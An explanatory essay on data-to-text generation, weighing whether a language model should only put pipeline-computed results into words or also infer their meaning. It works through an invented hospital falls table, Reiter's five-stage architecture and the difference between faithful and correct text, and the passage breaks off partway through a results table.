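# Should a language model only put computed results into words, or also infer what they mean?

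## From a table of results to a written report

Data-to-text generation is the automatic writing of text from structured data, such as a weather forecast from predicted temperatures, a nurse's handover note from a baby's monitor readings, or an election story from a table of votes. Many current systems do this in two steps. First, ordinary software, called the pipeline, computes the results by fixed rules and stores them in a structured form, called the evidence record. The pipeline is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Then a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more, writes the report from the evidence record.

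People who build such systems disagree about how much to leave to the model. They could use it only to word the results, or also to work out which results matter, how they compare, what explains them and what the reader should do about them.

An invented hospital with three wards is enough to show the difference. The numbers are patient falls.

| Ward | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 15 | 12 |
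| B | 10 | 13 |
| C | 13 | 15 |

### What the table settles

Suppose the evidence record holds only these six counts. A writer reporting on ward A can stay very close to them or go far beyond them.

| What the writer does | Example | Does the table settle it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies a value | Ward A had 12 falls in 2025. | Yes |
| Computes a change | Ward A had 20% fewer falls than in 2024. | Yes |
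| Compares rows | Ward A was the only ward to improve. | Yes, if "improve" means fewer falls |
| Chooses what to mention first | The report opens with ward A. | No |
| Picks a loaded word | Falls in ward A dropped sharply. | The drop, but not "sharply" |
| Names a cause | Falls in ward A dropped because nurses began hourly rounds. | The drop, but not the cause |
| Makes a recommendation | Wards B and C should start hourly rounds. | No |

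The percentage is arithmetic, since (15 − 12) / 15 = 0.2. Comparisons across rows also have exact truth conditions, though they look more like interpretation. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) takes these conditions from formal semantics, where "most R are S" is true when |R ∩ S| > ½|R|. Let R be the three wards and S the wards with more falls in 2025 than in 2024. The overlap contains wards B and C, which is more than half of the three, so "most wards had more falls" is true. "All wards had more falls" is false, because it requires every member of R to be in S and ward A is not. A short program can therefore check each statement against the table, which is how Eida and colleagues test what models write.

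Nothing comparable exists for the choice of what to mention first. Falls in the whole hospital rose from 38 to 40. A report reads as good news if it opens with ward A and as bad news if it opens with the total, even if every sentence is true.

"Sharply" is a different problem. The drop from 15 falls to 12 sounds large when described as a fifth and small when described as three falls. If falls happen independently of one another and ward A was equally dangerous in both years, its 27 falls would still split at least as unevenly as 15 and 12 about 70% of the time. If a hospital adopted a rule that "sharply" means a change of at least 25%, the table and the rule together would establish that the word doesn't apply here. Without such a rule, a writer who uses the word is making a judgement.

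The table has no column for what the nurses did, so it can't establish the cause, and chance is also a plausible explanation. The recommendation depends on identifying the cause correctly and on what hourly rounds cost.

*Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (2021) grades sentences about charts in much the same way. The first level covers the chart's parts, such as its title and axes. The second covers statistics and comparisons that software can compute from the data, the third covers trends that somebody has to perceive, and the fourth covers explanations that draw on outside knowledge. The 90 sighted readers in the study ranked trends and explanations as most useful. The 30 blind readers preferred statistics and trends, and ranked explanations among the least useful content, along with axis labels. So even a perfectly reliable writer would have to decide how much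 interpretation to offer based on who is reading.

### Narrating and inferring

Narrating means putting the results in the evidence record into words without adding content. Inferring content means stating something the record does not contain, such as a new comparison, a cause, a judgement of importance or a recommendation. Both terms apply to individual claims. A claim is the smallest statement in a report that can be true or false by itself. "Falls in ward A dropped because nurses began hourly rounds" contains three claims: falls dropped, nurses began hourly rounds, and the rounds explain the drop. The third is an attribution, a claim that one thing explains another.

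Whether a sentence narrates or infers depends as much on the record as on the sentence. A model that has only the six counts and writes "20% fewer" is inferring, though by very safe arithmetic, but it would be narrating if the pipeline had already computed and stored the 20%. The same holds in principle for the rest of the list. A pipeline can contain a rule for when to write "sharply", a statistical test that must succeed before a cause enters the record, or a standing recommendation for any ward whose falls rise by more than a quarter. A model that only narrates can therefore still produce a report full of comparisons and advice, if someone has built the software to work them out.

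### Reiter's five stages

The usual map of the work between data and text comes from Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen. Reiter (2007), in *An Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems*, proposed a sequence of four components. The textbook version, which Reiter (2024), in *Natural Language Generation*, lays out, splits the last of them in two. The ward table would go through the five stages roughly like this:

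- Signal analysis finds patterns in the numbers. Ward A is down 3 (20%), ward B is up 3 (30%), ward C is up 2 (15%), and the total is up 2 (5%).
- Data interpretation turns patterns into messages that somebody might want to hear. Ward A is the only ward with fewer falls. Ward B had the largest rise.
- Document planning selects messages and puts them in order. Start with the total, follow it with ward A as a contrast, leave out the rest.
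- Microplanning chooses words and sentence structure. Use one sentence with two clauses, join them with "but", and use the verb "rise" for the total.
- Surface realisation produces grammatical text: "Falls rose from 38 to 40, but ward A had fewer than the year before."

Signal analysis is harder with real data than with six clean counts. Much of Reiter's experience comes from Babytalk, a family of systems that summarised the records of babies in intensive care. The heart-rate signal sometimes dropped to zero because a sensor had lost contact with the baby's skin, and the software had to recognise that the heart had not stopped. In the hospital's fall counts, the equivalent problem would be two nurses each filing a report of the same fall.

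Signal analysis also has to find patterns that readers will recognise. Reiter gives the example of a driver who speeds up from 15 to 32 miles per hour. A regression line from 17 to 33 is the better statistical fit, but most readers find a sentence with those numbers confusing and prefer the actual start and end values.

Data interpretation requires knowledge of the subject. Someone has to know that a fall matters more than a late meal, or how large a rise should worry a ward manager. Reiter reports that developers often spend more time on this stage than on any other. Causal links also belong in this stage, such as "the baby's heart rate increased because of a nappy change". They are hard to get right, but make the text much more useful when they are correct.

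Document planning includes content selection, which means deciding which results to mention. Poor selection can make a report confusing even when every sentence is true, as happened with an early version of Babytalk. It mentioned only the events it scored as important, and it scored sudden changes higher than slow ones. One text therefore described a measure of blood oxygen as suddenly decreasing to 8.1 and later suddenly decreasing to 9.3. Users complained that this made no sense. The program had left out a rise to 19 between the two decreases because the rise was too slow to count as important. The fix was to mention the rise anyway, because the decreases were confusing without it.

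### From rules to a single network

For decades people wrote rules and algorithms for all five stages. FoG, the first commercial system, began writing weather forecasts this way in 1992. Babytalk, a later and much more elaborate system, used standard signal-processing algorithms to find artefacts and trends, hand-written rules to interpret them, scripts and a special algorithm to plan the document, and a software library for the grammar. According to *Neural data-to-text generation* (Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues, 2019), rule-based systems had separate modules because developers could reuse a module in the next application and because rules that went directly from input to finished text were generally too complex to write.

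Neural networks removed the second reason. Given enough examples of data paired with text, a network can learn the whole mapping at once. *What to talk about and how?* (2015) describes an early system that learned content selection and surface realisation jointly from databases paired with texts, without labels showing which records each text drew on. Part of the network learned to select records, first roughly and then more finely, while the rest learned to phrase the result. For the hospital, the training material would be thousands of old tables, each with the paragraph an analyst wrote about it. If the analysts liked to open with whichever ward had improved, the network would probably learn to do the same, and no line of code would contain that rule.

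Some of the best-known data-to-text tests from this period cover only part of the job. In WebNLG, for example, a system is given a handful of facts and has to express them in words. *Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg and Lin, 2025), a short survey with the same title as Reiter's book, notes that such tests require no signal analysis and no decision about what to include. A good score on WebNLG is therefore evidence that a system can phrase facts well, but not much evidence that it would have noticed that ward A was the exception.

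Large language models then removed the need for a training set. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, anyone has been able to paste the ward table into a prompt and ask for a paragraph. All five kinds of decision still have to be made, as Reiter points out about single-step neural systems generally, but they happen inside the network, where nobody can inspect them separately.

### Which stages the model gets

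A builder can stop the pipeline after any stage and pass the results so far to the model. In *An Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems*, a blog post looking back at the 2007 paper, Reiter (2022) recalls that researchers at the time expected machine learning to be useful only for signal analysis, and says that by 2022 it could in principle do any of the stages. The technology therefore no longer determines which stages to give the model, so people have to debate that choice.

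A model that only narrates results handles microplanning and surface realisation. If it must also work out what the results mean, it takes on document planning and data interpretation. A model given the raw incident reports and told only to "write a summary" handles all five stages. *Think Fast, Talk Smart* (2026) describes a current sleep-tracking system in which the model mostly narrates. Code computes the comparisons, ranks the measurements and decides whether the evidence permits an attribution before the model writes the prose. Reiter divided the work similarly in *LLMs and Data-to-text* (2023).

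Older accounts of the field divide the work into what to say and how to say it. The dispute is mostly about whether the model should decide the first part, but it also involves the second. Choosing a word such as "sharply" is part of microplanning, which belongs to the second part, yet it can require a judgment about what the results mean. Reiter uses the example of a share price that is either "inching up" or "skyrocketing". In a rule-based system, a developer would ask financial journalists when they use each verb and write a rule accordingly, but a language model will pick a verb even without such a rule.

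Writers disagree about what even ordinary phrases mean. When Reiter and colleagues examined how five weather forecasters used "by evening", one meant midnight in 80 of 91 cases, while another mostly meant six o'clock. A model confined to the last two stages can therefore still infer content through its choice of adverbs, unless the record also specifies how strong the language may be.

### Faithful and correct

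A text is faithful if its claims match the evidence record, whether or not the record is right. It is correct if its claims are true of the world and answer the question the reader has. The two can come apart in both directions:

- "Ward A had 12 falls in 2025" is faithful but incorrect if a clerk filed three of ward A's falls under ward B.
- "Ward A switched to lower beds in 2025" is correct but unfaithful if the ward did switch, a reader wants to know what changed there, and the record contains nothing about beds.

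The clerk's slip is an upstream error, a mistake in the data, method or rules that comes before the writing. It would be a serious one, because with the three falls counted in the correct ward, ward A had 15 falls in both years and ward B had 10 in both, so the data don't support the story about ward A.

The distinction draws heavily on research on summarising documents. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted anything the source does not support as a hallucination, but exempted paraphrases and whatever a reader can infer from the source. By that standard, "20% fewer" is faithful to the six counts even if the model did the division itself, so a text can include inferences and still be faithful. The researchers called true additions "factual hallucinations". One summary in their study correctly gave 2016 as the year of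 a London mayoral election, though the year did not appear in the article. They were willing to accept such additions if they improved the summary, but noted that the field had no consensus on this.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the two standards formally for answers to quiz-like questions. R ⊨ c means that the reference R gives sufficient evidence for a claim c. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold. It fails on factual correctness if it contains a claim that R contradicts, or a specific claim that is false. A true statement about the beds therefore fails on faithfulness but passes on factual correctness.

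That definition of correctness still depends on the reference, since contradicting R counts as an error. This is reasonable when R is a vetted answer to a trivia question, but not when R is an evidence record that may itself be wrong. After the clerk's slip, for example, "ward A had 15 falls in 2025" is true even though it contradicts the record.

Published evaluations do not use these words consistently. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) warn in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* that two experiments can use the same name for scores that measure different things. It helps to ask what the evaluators compared the text with. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record how they ran an evaluation, includes this question, with separate answers for quality relative to the system's input and quality relative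 to something outside the system, such as a source of real-world knowledge.

A correct report also needs more than true sentences. Suppose ward A had 30 beds in 2024 and 20 in 2025. Falls per bed would have risen from 0.5 to 0.6, so "20% fewer falls" would mislead a manager who wants to know whether the ward has become safer, even though the clerk filed everything properly and the arithmetic is right.

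## The case for letting the model only put results into words

The case for a model that only narrates rests on four premises:

1. The pipeline computes what its specification says it should compute.
2. Those results, computed from the data the pipeline receives, are a true answer to the reader's question.
3. The text preserves every result in the evidence record.
4. The text adds nothing to the record.

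If all four premises hold, the report is correct, even if the model is bad at statistics. Premise 3 means that a reader takes every result in the evidence record from the text, and premise 4 means that the reader takes no other claims from it, so the text and the record have the same content. That content is what the specification asks for (premise 1), and it truthfully answers the question (premise 2).

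The argument also has a practical advantage, because some of the checking takes little work. Developers can settle most of premises 1 and 2 before the system writes its first report, and need to return to them only when the code, the data or the readers change. Premises 3 and 4 must be checked for every text, but this only requires comparing two documents. Someone who has never worked in a hospital can see that the record for ward A contains nothing about hourly rounds. To find out whether the rounds reduced falls, the same person would have to investigate the ward, and if the model is free to name causes, each cause it names needs a new investigation.

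The premises are sufficient for a correct report, but not necessary. A model that adds a true and useful explanation violates premise 4, yet the reader may be better off. So the argument gives people a way to know when they can trust a report, but it doesn't show that narrated reports are more useful.

### What the pipeline guarantees

The pipeline can guarantee only premise 1. All four could fail for the ward report:

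| Premise | How it could fail | What would reveal the failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The pipeline follows its specification | The code subtracts the years in the wrong order, so ward A's drop becomes a rise | Software tests |
| 2. The results answer the question | The manager wants falls per bed, but the specification asks for falls | A conversation with the manager |
| 3. The text preserves every result | The report leaves out the hospital total | Looking for each result in the text |
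| 4. The text adds nothing | The report credits hourly rounds | Looking for each claim in the record |

Even premise 1 depends on testing, because a deterministic program with a bug produces the same wrong number every time. Reiter writes in the 2024 textbook that rule-based systems will never go "off the rails", but only "assuming no software bugs".

Premise 2 is a human judgement. *Understanding what users want from NLG* (Reiter, 2025) describes interviews, surveys and mock-ups that a group at Aberdeen used to find out what readers need from generated text. For example, people who used a model that predicts the success of IVF treatment wanted to know why it didn't use features they thought were important. Software tests would not have revealed that question, because the model could leave out those features and still work as its developers intended. These studies had 50 participants or fewer,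 so they can miss needs that only a few users have. Reiter expects such work to stay important even where building the system becomes trivial.

The pipeline can't guarantee premises 3 and 4, because it finishes before the text is written. Reiter found a simple failure of premise 4 in early 2023, after giving ChatGPT made-up figures for wind speed, precipitation and temperature. The summary ended with "It appears to be a sunny day", although the data contained nothing about sun or cloud. This was a reasonable guess with so little rain in the figures, and a reader could easily have taken it for one of the results.

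A text can also add content without adding a sentence. In an example from Reiter's textbook, a baby's record shows that a nurse gave the baby morphine and that the baby vomited. If a writer joins the two events with "and", readers may conclude that the morphine caused the vomiting. Both events are in R, but the causal link is only in T. Babytalk's developers were therefore very cautious about combining sentences. In a 2020 post, Reiter counted misleading words and wrong inferences from context as accuracy errors, along with wrong facts. A check for premise 4 that only looks up numbers and names would miss most errors of the first two kinds.

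### Reiter's view in 2023 and since

In June 2023 Reiter wrote that language models were poor at signal analysis and data interpretation and that it was a mistake to expect them to do either. Everyone Reiter had recently asked, in universities and companies, recommended doing the analysis outside the model and giving it the insights.

That advice rested on two reasons. One was an observation about the models of the time, which is now out of date. The other was the view that analysis is the wrong job for this kind of tool. Reiter supported that view mainly by remarking that these tools are, after all, language models, which is a weak reason because a system's name doesn't determine what it can learn to do.

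In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the 1st Symposium on Natural Language Generation Evaluations*, Reiter accepts that language models usually write better texts than earlier technologies did, and sometimes better ones than people do. Reiter's main concern is now the worst case. Reiter considers it unacceptable for a medical system to give good output 99.9% of the time and harmful output 0.1% of the time. At a thousand reports a day, that would mean an average of one harmful report every day.

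This argument is better than the one from 2023 because a higher average score doesn't refute it. But it also applies to a model that only puts results into words, since such a model can still drop a "not" once in a thousand reports. The argument therefore supports checking the text at least as strongly as it supports keeping the analysis in the pipeline.

Not everyone agrees that models' ability is no longer a problem. Onderková (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, writes that models which turn structured data into insights are fluent but remain factually unreliable and struggle to make consistent logical inferences. A thesis proposal needs an unsolved problem, so this is better read as a researcher's assessment than as a measurement. *Think Fast, Talk Smart* tests this ability directly by moving steps of a sleep report's analysis from code to the model.

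### How developers apply the division

Reiter's group has kept building systems with this split. *An End-to-End System for Culturally-Attuned Driving Feedback* (Thompson, Yi and Reiter, 2025) describes a phone app for drivers in Nigeria. Rules detect speeding and harsh braking, a decision tree flags trips where the driver may have been drinking, and language models write safety tips and weekly reports.

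The software uses keywords to look up the relevant passage of the Nigerian Highway Code for the tips. The developers avoided searching by meaning because it might return a similar rule that was legally the wrong one. They describe the lookup as guaranteeing "100% factual grounding", but that covers only the passage in the prompt, and a model still writes the tip. The paper gives no error rate for the texts, although 90 drivers took part in the pilot.

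*Behavioral Intelligence Platforms* (2026) gives the strictest version of the rule, for a system that reports on what people do in a software product. The model must not calculate anything, assert anything outside the facts it receives, or use causal language where those facts support only an association.

The paper's own example shows how hard it is to keep the last rule, about causal language. Of the users who imported data, 58% went on to "convert", meaning they took the step the company wanted, compared with only 3% of the others. This association may not be causal, because keen users may be more likely to do both. But the record's label for importing data is "activation driver", which sounds like a cause, so a model has to depart from the record to obey the rule.

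*RECON* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember and combine information, describes its design as "deterministic code for truth, LLMs for language". Code first sets the facts of an invented investigation, and a model then turns them one at a time into about 800 log entries. The model may choose the phrasing and tone but may not change a time, a fact or a relationship between people.

### Microsoft's sorted fields

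Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) explains how a team can decide which fields to keep away from the model. The engineers wanted to turn industrial shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. Their prototype gave a model the whole log and asked for the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, but none had content in every required section. The incoming crew could have seen no pending tasks in a summary because the model had left them out. Premise 3 had failed, yet the summaries still read well enough for a stakeholder to accept them.

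The engineers then listed every field of the summary in a spreadsheet and checked whether its value was already in the log. Timestamps, severity levels and the operators' descriptions were, so software now copies them. The log did not record whether a problem was still active, so the model determines that. More than half the fields could be copied, and the sorting took only hours. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the software uses the value from the log and records the discrepancy.

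The number of summaries with every required section rose from 0 of 15 to 7 (47%), then to 11 (73%) and finally to all 15. The eight failures that remained at 47% all came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions, which left sections empty. The engineers made the software write an entry listing what it had checked and stating that it had found nothing. The next crew can now tell a quiet shift from a software fault, but more than half of the improvement came from handling empty sections properly.

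The measure has limits, some of which the engineers point out. The logs were synthetic, and the score records whether sections have content, not whether the content is true. A summary that marked a leaking valve as repaired would still pass.

The model also puts very little into words in this system. It sorts records into sections and judges whether problems persist, while software copies the descriptions. The result is therefore good evidence for having software do the copying instead of models, but almost no evidence on whether models should interpret results.

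### Audit, repeatability, cost and regulators

Supporters of the split also have reasons that don't depend on how often models make mistakes, such as being able to audit the results. In Microsoft's system, every judgement by the model includes the number of a log entry, so an auditor can trace it to its source. Reiter notes in his textbook that transparency and testing matter especially where a company is legally liable for mistakes.

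Some developers also have to prove to a regulator that their texts are safe. Reiter considers this a major challenge when the texts come from a neural network that nobody can inspect. A hospital could give a regulator the code that counts falls and the tests for that code, but it has nothing similar for the model's choice of words.

Repeatability has the same limit. The pipeline will return the same counts tomorrow, but the model may word them differently, so one manager may read "fell" and another "fell sharply" when they request the same report.

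Reiter estimated in 2023 that a response from GPT-4 could cost ten cents or more and take five to ten seconds. A forecasting system that Reiter's company built for the UK Met Office aimed to cover 5,000 locations. At those rates, one round of forecasts would have cost at least $500 and taken between seven and fourteen hours if the model wrote them one after another. Reiter added that most other models were cheaper and faster. Moving the analysis into code reduces the work left for the model, but every report still requires a call to it.

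All these reasons favour ordinary software over a language model, so they support removing the model altogether at least as strongly as they support limiting it to putting results into words.

### Would a template do?

If the record fixes all the content, a developer could write each sentence once and leave gaps for the values, as in "Falls in [ward] [rose/fell] from [number] to [number]." Once somebody has checked this template, it satisfies premises 3 and 4 in every report and costs almost nothing to run. Tighter restrictions on the narrator seem to leave less for a model to do.

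Reiter (2024), in *The latest/trendiest tech isnt always appropriate*, made the related complaint that systems using an earlier kind of neural network either did simple tasks that templates could do easily or wrote text of unacceptable quality.

One reply is that templates get complicated quickly. Reiter's textbook includes one for basketball results that is meant to write "destroyed" for a win by 20 points or more, "edged" for a win by fewer than five, and "defeated" in between. Because of mistakes in its conditions, the version in the book's preprint describes a ten-point win by the second team as "edged" and a tie as a narrow win for the first team. The template is only an illustration, but it contains these mistakes despite having just seven branches. But a couple of test scores would expose both mistakes, and once fixed they would not come back, whereas editing a prompt can't fix a model's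 recurring errors as reliably.

A model can also adapt the text to its readers. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes a system for explaining machine-learning predictions in which an evidence card limits what the text may contain, and a separate plan sets the order, detail, tone and terminology for a particular audience. The model writes from both, and a reviewing component then evaluates the draft. Developers using templates would need separate sets for each audience and each language, since French turns "de le" into "du" and Mandarin needs classifiers in some noun phrases. Models handle such grammar without any rules, though people told Reiter in 2023 that GPT did poorly in languages with few resources.

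Adapting to an audience is probably the most valuable thing a model adds, but it is also where premise 4 is hardest to keep. A version of the ward report for worried families might open with ward A and soften the hospital total, making the same numbers read as good news. A model that chooses the order and emphasis itself is inferring content, whereas people can check those choices if the plan for each audience fixes them.

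*RECON* gives a different reason for avoiding templates: an AI agent could pass the test by spotting their fixed patterns. That concern hardly matters for a hospital, where a manager may like finding the same sentence in the same place every month.

Language models can now write rules for turning data into text, which weakens the remaining objection that templates and rules take too much work to write. A description of a 2026–2028 project at ÚFAL, a linguistics institute at Charles University in Prague, calls rule-based methods "reliable but rigid and unscalable", while noting that medicine, law and journalism still rely on them. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) gave a model facts from WebNLG and a sentence expressing them, and asked for a short program that would produce the sentence. Software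 ran each program, compared its output with the sentence and sent failures back for correction. This produced 3,408 rules in under seven hours.

The finished rule-based system no longer used the language model. It wrote the texts for the whole test set in 3 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the same model took 6,360 seconds on a graphics processor when prompted to write them directly. Experts who examined 75 examples found awkward or ungrammatical language in 13% of the rule-based texts and 19% of the model's. They found major hallucinations in 13% of the rule-based texts and 7% of the model's, but that is about ten texts against five, so the difference could easily be chance.

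Still, ten bad texts out of 75 show that rules don't automatically satisfy premise 4. Warczyński and colleagues suspect that some errors came from the rules and others from example sentences that a model had written. The advantage of the rules is that a programmer could correct errors quickly, fixing five of the faulty examples in an average of three minutes each without help from AI.

In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) had several AI agents design, write and test a rule-based generator without any human-written example texts. Reiter pointed out in May 2026 that complex prompts also need to be designed, tested and maintained, much like other software.

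Avoiding the work of writing rules is therefore a much weaker reason to use a model than it was when people had to write every rule. For the ward table, with three wards, one language and one manager, a template is the better choice. A model is worth using when findings combine in ways that developers can't list in advance, or when the same findings have to reach many kinds of readers. Both experiments with automatically written rules used small sets of simple facts, so they are weak evidence about reports of several pages.

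Developers can also use both neural and rule-based text. Reiter's textbook describes a design in which software tests the neural text for accuracy errors, publishes it if it finds none, and otherwise uses the rule-based text. How far readers can trust the fluent neural text depends on how many errors the test can catch.

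## The case for letting the model decide what the results mean

Even if a hospital ran its template every month and never printed a false sentence, the ward manager would still have to work out whether ward A had become safer or only had a lucky year, and whether wards B and C needed attention. Some researchers want the language model to do part of that work. They argue that readers need findings more than restated values, that nobody can write rules for every pattern worth reporting, and that interpretation requires knowledge the evidence record doesn't contain.

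### What readers need and what rules miss

*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026) reviews 58 systems that derive answers from tables. It starts from the view that people rarely want the values in a table for their own sake. In its example, a public-health officer planning a traffic policy asks for the average nitrogen dioxide level in each borough of a city. Software can compute these averages exactly, but they can mislead the officer because they describe the air where the city put its sensors, which may not be where people are breathing it.

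A writer who knew why the officer was asking could have pointed this out. Gomm and colleagues found that most systems don't relate a result to the reader's purpose or mention its limits, and that evaluations mainly check the final value and treat further explanation as noise.

People on the other side of the dispute accept much of this. In *Content is King in NLG* (natural language generation), Reiter (2021) wrote that users care most about whether a text tells them something interesting, useful and accurate. Two years later, Reiter gave the importance of content as a reason for doing the analysis outside the model. So the fact that readers care about content doesn't settle whether the model should do the analysis.

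The argument about rules distinguishes the two sides more clearly. In most of the systems that Gomm and colleagues reviewed, developers fixed the order of the steps in advance. Gomm and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a system predictable and easier to trace, but it can't adapt when the data differ from what the developers assumed. For example, a system that collects all its tables before it begins the analysis can't go back for one that only turns out to be relevant halfway through. Suppose ward B's extra falls all happened on nights when the ward was short of staff. A pipeline that compares wards and years will miss this because nobody programmed it to check staffing.

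Software could test every subgroup, but the results would still have to be narrowed down. If the incident reports had ten columns with three possible values each, and a search could either fix or ignore each column, there would be 4¹⁰ subgroups, or about a million. Testing them all is feasible, but if the software flagged every subgroup whose result would occur by chance 5% of the time, it would flag around 50,000 even if there were no real patterns. A language model can help choose which ones to look at because it has learned enough about hospitals to rank night staffing above the day of the month. But a model that picks one striking pattern out of thousands may also have picked a chance result, and a reader who sees only the finished sentence can't tell how many patterns it passed over.

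*KAHAN* (2025), a system that writes reports from financial tables, is designed around the third argument. It uses a language model's knowledge of the domain to guide the search for findings. The alternative is for experts to compile that knowledge by hand, which is slow, and apply it after the statistics are finished, when the interpretation may no longer fit the pattern. I think this argument is good for general knowledge but weak for local knowledge.

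A model may have learned that falls per patient matter more than total falls, but it can't account for ward A closing ten beds if neither the record nor its training data mentions the closure.

None of the three arguments shows that a language model has to do the interpreting. Gomm and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a system should use language models, classical algorithms or something else.

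### Three kinds of inference

The risk of letting a model infer content depends on the kind of inference, because some kinds are much easier to check than others.

| Kind of inference | Ward example | What a checker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows logically from the record | Ward A was the only ward with fewer falls | The record |
| Needs background knowledge | Ward A became safer | The record, and facts about patients, beds and reporting |
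| Needs a judgement of importance | The rise in ward B is the main news | A reader with a purpose |

If a claim follows logically from the record (R ⊨ c), a program can check it. Eida and colleagues had four models write about 20 statements on each of 100 invented tables. Each model then wrote code to test its own statements, seeing the column names but not the values. The smallest model never mentioned anything from outside the tables, yet by this test fewer than half of its statements were true. Looking for outside content is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether the statements follow from the table.

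The checking code also made mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 91% of a sample of 2,400 statements. It rejected about 9% of the true statements, sometimes because it treated "most" as "all", and accepted about 8% of the false ones, so it was about equally likely to misjudge either kind. Eida and colleagues conclude that the test errs on the side of caution, because in 172 of the 211 disagreements the code had rejected a true statement, but the sample contained about four times as many true statements as false ones.

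A claim c that requires background knowledge follows from the record R only when combined with further premises B, so that R ∪ B ⊨ c. Checking it means finding out whether the premises are true and whether the claim follows from them and the record. For example, inferring "Ward A became safer" from a drop in falls requires premises about how many patients the ward had, how frail they were and whether nurses reported falls in the same way in both years. The drop must also be more than chance.

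Gomm and colleagues rank claims by how much they assume. Descriptive claims concern only the observed data. Inferential claims concern the process that produced the data, such as a ward's underlying risk, and causal claims concern what would happen if somebody intervened. The same data can fit many causal accounts that imply different effects of an intervention, so rechecking the fall counts will never show that hourly rounds work. The hospital would need other evidence, such as a trial that randomly assigned wards to start the rounds.

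Judging importance also requires knowing what the reader is trying to do, not just facts about the wards. Onderková proposes measuring part of what makes a finding interesting as information gain, D_KL(P_post ∥ P_prior), which is how much a sentence changes the reader's beliefs. If the reader becomes certain of something they previously gave probability p, the gain is log₂(1/p) bits. A manager who was 90% sure that ward A had improved gains 0.15 bits from hearing it, and one who thought it only 10% likely gains 3.3 bits.

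A very surprising fact can still be trivial. A more direct check of importance is to ask readers which findings they needed, or to test whether they make better decisions with the report. Both are much slower than running code, and the results may not apply to other readers.

### Onderková's argument about missing premises

In her 2026 thesis proposal, Onderková argues for inference and explains why it goes wrong. Her example of a shallow statement is that a region recorded 12 incidents this year. A deeper one is that its incidents fell by 20% while most other regions' rose, despite the region accounting for nearly a third of the total. Arithmetic can produce everything in the deeper statement except "despite", which implies that a region with so many incidents was unlikely to improve.

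An inference is valid only if its premises are complete, and tables almost never include all the premises an interesting claim needs. People and models fill the gaps in different ways, usually without saying so. A claim can then be wrong even though every calculation is right, and two evaluators can disagree about whether it is faithful because they assumed different things.

Some of these assumptions concern the table itself. Onderková found Wikipedia tables that mixed kilograms and pounds in one column, or listed a referee among the players. If the ward table had a row of totals, a model that treated every row as a ward would report four wards and count every fall twice. Other assumptions concern context, such as whether a low rating is good or bad. "Fresh breeze" means a particular range of wind speeds to a meteorologist but not to most other people.

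Onderková argues that more capable models won't necessarily solve this, and may only make subtler unintentional assumptions. This is plausible because better reasoning doesn't supply a missing premise. However good a model is at statistics, it can't work out from six counts whether ward A closed any beds. But a better model might also be better at noticing that it needs this information, and the proposal doesn't measure how unstated assumptions change with ability.

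She proposes that the model state its assumptions and, where several are plausible, show the reader more than one interpretation. For example, the model could write, "If ward A treated as many patients in both years, its rate of falls dropped by 20%," instead of writing that ward A became safer. This claim follows from the record without background knowledge because it includes the missing premise. Software can check the arithmetic, and the manager, who probably knows how many patients the ward treated, can check the premise.

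Onderková also proposes a score for how well a claim is grounded:

LG = e^(−f(A, M)), where A = Σ w(i)

A is the sum of w(i) over the assumptions that a claim needs but doesn't state, where w(i) is the number of plausible ways to interpret assumption i. Suppose "ward A became safer" leaves open whether to count falls per patient, per bed or per day, and whether to count all falls or only those that caused injuries. Then A = 3 + 2 = 5. M counts misleading claims, such as "Alice has two cookies" when Bob also has two, which wrongly suggests a difference. The function f is still undefined, and there is not yet a reliable way to count interpretations, since a persistent critic can nearly always think of another one.

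Finding the missing assumptions has been the hard part so far. In one approach, a model translates a statement into a query in Prolog, a logic programming language, and software checks the query against the table. When Onderková inspected 20 statements flagged as containing presuppositions, only two had missing assumptions and another two were misleading. A model asked directly to spot missing assumptions flagged 29% of statements, which she considers too many.

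A report that listed every assumption would also be unreadable. Gomm and colleagues suggest a way to decide which ones to mention, using the question "What is the average income in Paris?" By convention this means Paris in France, so the system can go ahead. Paris could still mean the city proper or the whole metropolitan area, so the system may choose one but must disclose the choice. If the user had not named a place, the system should ask for one. The ward report should say whether it uses falls per bed or falls per patient, but it probably doesn't need to say that 2025 means the calendar year.

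Models that are allowed to infer don't necessarily make interesting inferences. When Onderková and colleagues let models choose what kind of statement to make about recent Wikipedia tables, the models strongly favoured simple facts and made fewer rankings and comparisons than human writers did. A later system, in which a model wrote database queries before writing the text, produced fewer incorrect statements but more misleading ones.

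### What restriction costs

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring how much usefulness, if any, a language model's reports lose when the model is restricted. In *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, they trained a conventional machine-learning model to predict stock returns from 30 measures, such as a stock's recent momentum. They then used SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs, to compute how much each measure mattered in each of six months. A language model, Qwen3-32B, explained the changes between months with varying amounts of help from software.

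| What the language model received | Claims that matched the evidence | Correct on trends | Correct on which measure overtook which |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six months of raw values | 70% | 34% | 53% |
| The same, plus computed changes and trends | 90% | 99% | 57% |
| The same, plus computed overtakings | 99.6% | 93% | 100% |

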